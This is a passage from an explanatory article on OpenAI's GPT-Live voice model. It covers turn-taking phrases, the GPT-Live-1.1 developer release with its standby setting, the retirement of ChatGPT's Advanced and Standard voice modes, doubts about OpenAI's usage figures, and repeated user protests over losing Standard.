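"Checking" becomes tiresome with repetition, though, and someone planning a weekend away might hear it ten times if they ask ten questions that each need a search. A friend checking a timetable would say "hang on" once, "Saturday, right?" the next time, and sometimes nothing at all. OpenAI's October change makes the phrases more varied, but the company did not say that users would hear fewer of them. It had addressed the number of phrases in September, when it told developers that GPT-Live-1 could handle silence without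 "narrating every step out loud".

A more specific phrase can also be more useful. If the model says "Saturday's last train, let me look", the user can tell which day it heard and say "No, Sunday" before the search is over. But that phrase takes about two seconds to say, compared with half a second for "checking", and the model has to choose between them without knowing how long the search will take. If the result is ready after one second, the longer phrase delays the answer by a second, unless the model stops partway through. If the search takes six seconds, the user hears four seconds of silence after the longer phrase and five and a half after the shorter one.

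### The developer release of 19 November

Developers got GPT-Live-1.1 five weeks after ChatGPT subscribers did. Its pronunciation and speech recognition are better in several languages, and its voice and accent stay more consistent when a conversation switches between languages, according to *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報). *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reported that OpenAI also claims the model recognizes letters and digits more reliably and follows instructions better.

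Recognizing characters and waiting for the speaker to finish are different skills. People read out a booking reference in groups, such as "B seven four", a pause, and then "D two". A model could hear every character correctly and still start its reply after "four".

Better instruction following may improve the timing more, because developers influence timing mainly through written instructions. If a clinic tells its assistant to let callers finish giving their date of birth, a model that follows instructions better should interrupt fewer of them. Neither news report gives a figure for the improvement or mentions a new control over speaking pace, acknowledgments or turn boundaries.

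The release added one setting that affects when the model can speak. Developers can now put GPT-Live-1 or GPT-Live-1.1 on standby after 5 to 60 seconds of silence from both sides. According to 自由時報, the model stops computing while the call stays connected, then resumes when somebody speaks. Standby costs two cents per minute instead of the usual five.

OpenAI introduced standby to save money, but it should also reduce false starts during long silences, because a model that isn't computing can't start speaking. The table extends the earlier example of a ten-minute silence, with 80-millisecond frames and a 0.14% chance of a false start in each. The costs exclude any background model.

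| Standby begins after | Decisions whether to speak | Chance of a false start | Cost of the voice model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 7,500 | Almost 100% | $0.50 |
| 60 seconds | 750 | 65% | $0.23 |
| 5 seconds | About 62 | 8% | $0.20 |

Starting standby after 5 seconds instead of 60 barely changes the bill, but it is much better for a user who has asked for quiet. The error rate is only illustrative. The advantage shrinks if the user mutters to herself, because each remark takes the model out of standby and gives it new chances to reply.

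The system also has to detect speech while the model isn't computing, so a small speech detector has probably returned to part of it. This detector has an easier task than the old turn detector because it only has to detect that somebody has started talking. If a slammed door activates the model, the model can still stay silent. The system must also keep the first moments of sound, or "Don't book it" could reach the model as "book it".

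A model on standby also can't check on a caller who has gone silent, because it waits for her to speak first. A telephone service that wants its assistant to ask "Are you still there?" would need to make it ask before standby begins or prompt it in some other way.

### Advanced and Standard leave the settings

On 10 November, OpenAI announced in ChatGPT's release notes that it would retire both earlier modes. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*, reports that the company wants to unify the voice experience around GPT-Live. OpenAI plans to remove Advanced and Standard from the voice settings on 11 December and automatically move anyone who had selected either one to Live. Old voice conversations will stay in the chat history, where users can continue them by typing or speaking, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT’s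 Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026).

InternetUA's *Мінус два режими* (2026) says some business customers will move later, including those that work under FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services. It also reports that custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular purpose, will lose Advanced on 11 December.

Live video and screen sharing will keep using Advanced because GPT-Live doesn't support them yet. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI has not set a date for adding them or explained how people will open them after it removes Advanced from the menu.

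Turn-based conversation will therefore survive in ChatGPT for people who use the camera. A user who describes her radiator to ChatGPT gets the newer model, which can keep talking when she coughs, but if she points her phone's camera at the radiator, she gets the older model, which may stop. The newer model would probably help her more when she is using the camera, since she has one hand on the phone and the other on the radiator key.

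The move also means that OpenAI will keep audio from people who still use Standard for 30 days alongside the transcript, as it does for other Live users. With Standard, it normally deletes the audio after transcription.

### What the usage figures show

To support the decision, OpenAI said that voice use in ChatGPT had nearly doubled since GPT-Live's launch and that almost all voice users were now using GPT-Live. EconoTimes points out that OpenAI published no totals and did not explain how it had calculated the increase.

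The second figure is weak evidence of which mode users preferred, because OpenAI had made GPT-Live the default in July. People who never opened the voice settings moved to GPT-Live without choosing it, and many may not have known they could go back.

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 voice users never open the settings and so stay on GPT-Live. The other 50 try all three modes, and 40 of them go back to Advanced or Standard. GPT-Live would then have 96% of users, even though four-fifths of those who compared the modes preferred an older one. The split could equally be the other way round, with 40 of the 50 preferring GPT-Live. Its share would then be 99%, so OpenAI's figure would look much the same in either case.

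OpenAI has better evidence of preference from its launch evaluation, in which raters favored GPT-Live over Advanced Voice Mode in about three-quarters of cases. But the evaluation did not cover Standard, the mode users had campaigned to keep a year earlier.

The growth in use is harder to dismiss. The default determines which voice mode people get, but if most users had found GPT-Live irritating, they could have gone back to typing. Still, "use" could refer to people, conversations or minutes. In a comment published by OpenAI, Yelp's chief technology officer said that callers to its telephone assistant speak in fuller sentences with GPT-Live-1. If ChatGPT users do the same, minutes could rise even if the number of users didn't.

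On 23 September, OpenAI also added plugins to Live, which connect it to other apps, and let people use voice to create documents, presentations and spreadsheets. Some of the increase may come from these features, the general growth of ChatGPT or the end of the summer holidays. To separate these effects from that of better turn-taking, OpenAI would have had to leave a random group of users on Advanced and compare how much they talked with how much Live users did.

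### The reprieve of September 2025

OpenAI had tried to retire Standard before. In August 2025 it planned to remove the mode on 9 September and keep only Advanced, renamed ChatGPT Voice. Many users objected because they preferred the older voice's sound and approach, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode*, which describes that voice as relatively neutral.

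Other objections were about the answers. Standard read aloud what the text model had written, so users got the same quality of answer as they would have by typing. In *Concern*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a Pro subscriber who relied on voice at work and while driving wrote that Standard gave accurate GPT-5 output. Advanced sounded more human, but the subscriber found its answers shallow, incomplete and often wrong. Advanced also couldn't run the custom actions that connected the subscriber's own GPTs to notes and accounting software.

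A second thread, *Standard Voice retirement will break workflows for Pro users*, lists what Advanced would need to become a worthy successor, including longer and deeper answers, better memory, and hands-free use. The writer also wanted "emotional presence", meaning the ability to carry nuance from one reply to the next.

These users were willing to wait several seconds for a better answer, and none of these requests was for faster turn-taking. Some people had also valued Standard's hold-to-talk button.

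On the day OpenAI was due to remove Standard, it postponed the removal without setting a new date. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged that Standard was "special to many" and said the company wanted to get the transition right. Standard would stay available "while we address some of your feedback in Advanced Voice", according to the statement reproduced in AndroidSage's *ChatGPT Standard & Advanced Voice Mode To Stay, Reverts After Feedback* (2025). TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard* warned at the time that OpenAI could still replace the mode later.

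### Objections to the second attempt

GPT-Live meets some of the objections from 2025 because it can pass hard questions to a stronger model and use connected apps. However, the voice model still handles ordinary conversation, whereas in Standard the text model wrote every reply. A user who wants a careful answer to a casual question may therefore get a less careful one from GPT-Live than from Standard.

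According to EconoTimes, OpenAI acknowledges in its guidance on the change that people used to the older modes may find the move difficult, and says it is working on the depth of GPT-Live's answers, continuity between conversations and personalization. The first two were on the users' list in 2025. OpenAI has set the removal date without waiting for these improvements.

The protests resumed within a day of the announcement. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* describes a small but very vocal group complaining on Reddit and X. Even a small share of ChatGPT's voice users could be a lot of people. If 100 million people used voice and 1% of them had stayed with an older mode, a million would lose it.

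OpenAI had not changed its plan by the end of November. On the 30th, the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞) still gave 11 December as the date for retiring the two older voice modes, in *ChatGPTの旧音声2種とカスタムGPT、12月11日に終了 音声は新モデルへ自動で切り替え* (2026). Its headline also lists custom GPTs themselves as ending that day, whereas InternetUA reported that they would lose Advanced. A week later, users were petitioning OpenAI to keep Standard a second time, complaining that Live had a weaker memory and less personality, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *ChatGPT users petition OpenAI to spare 'Standard' voice for a second time* (2026).
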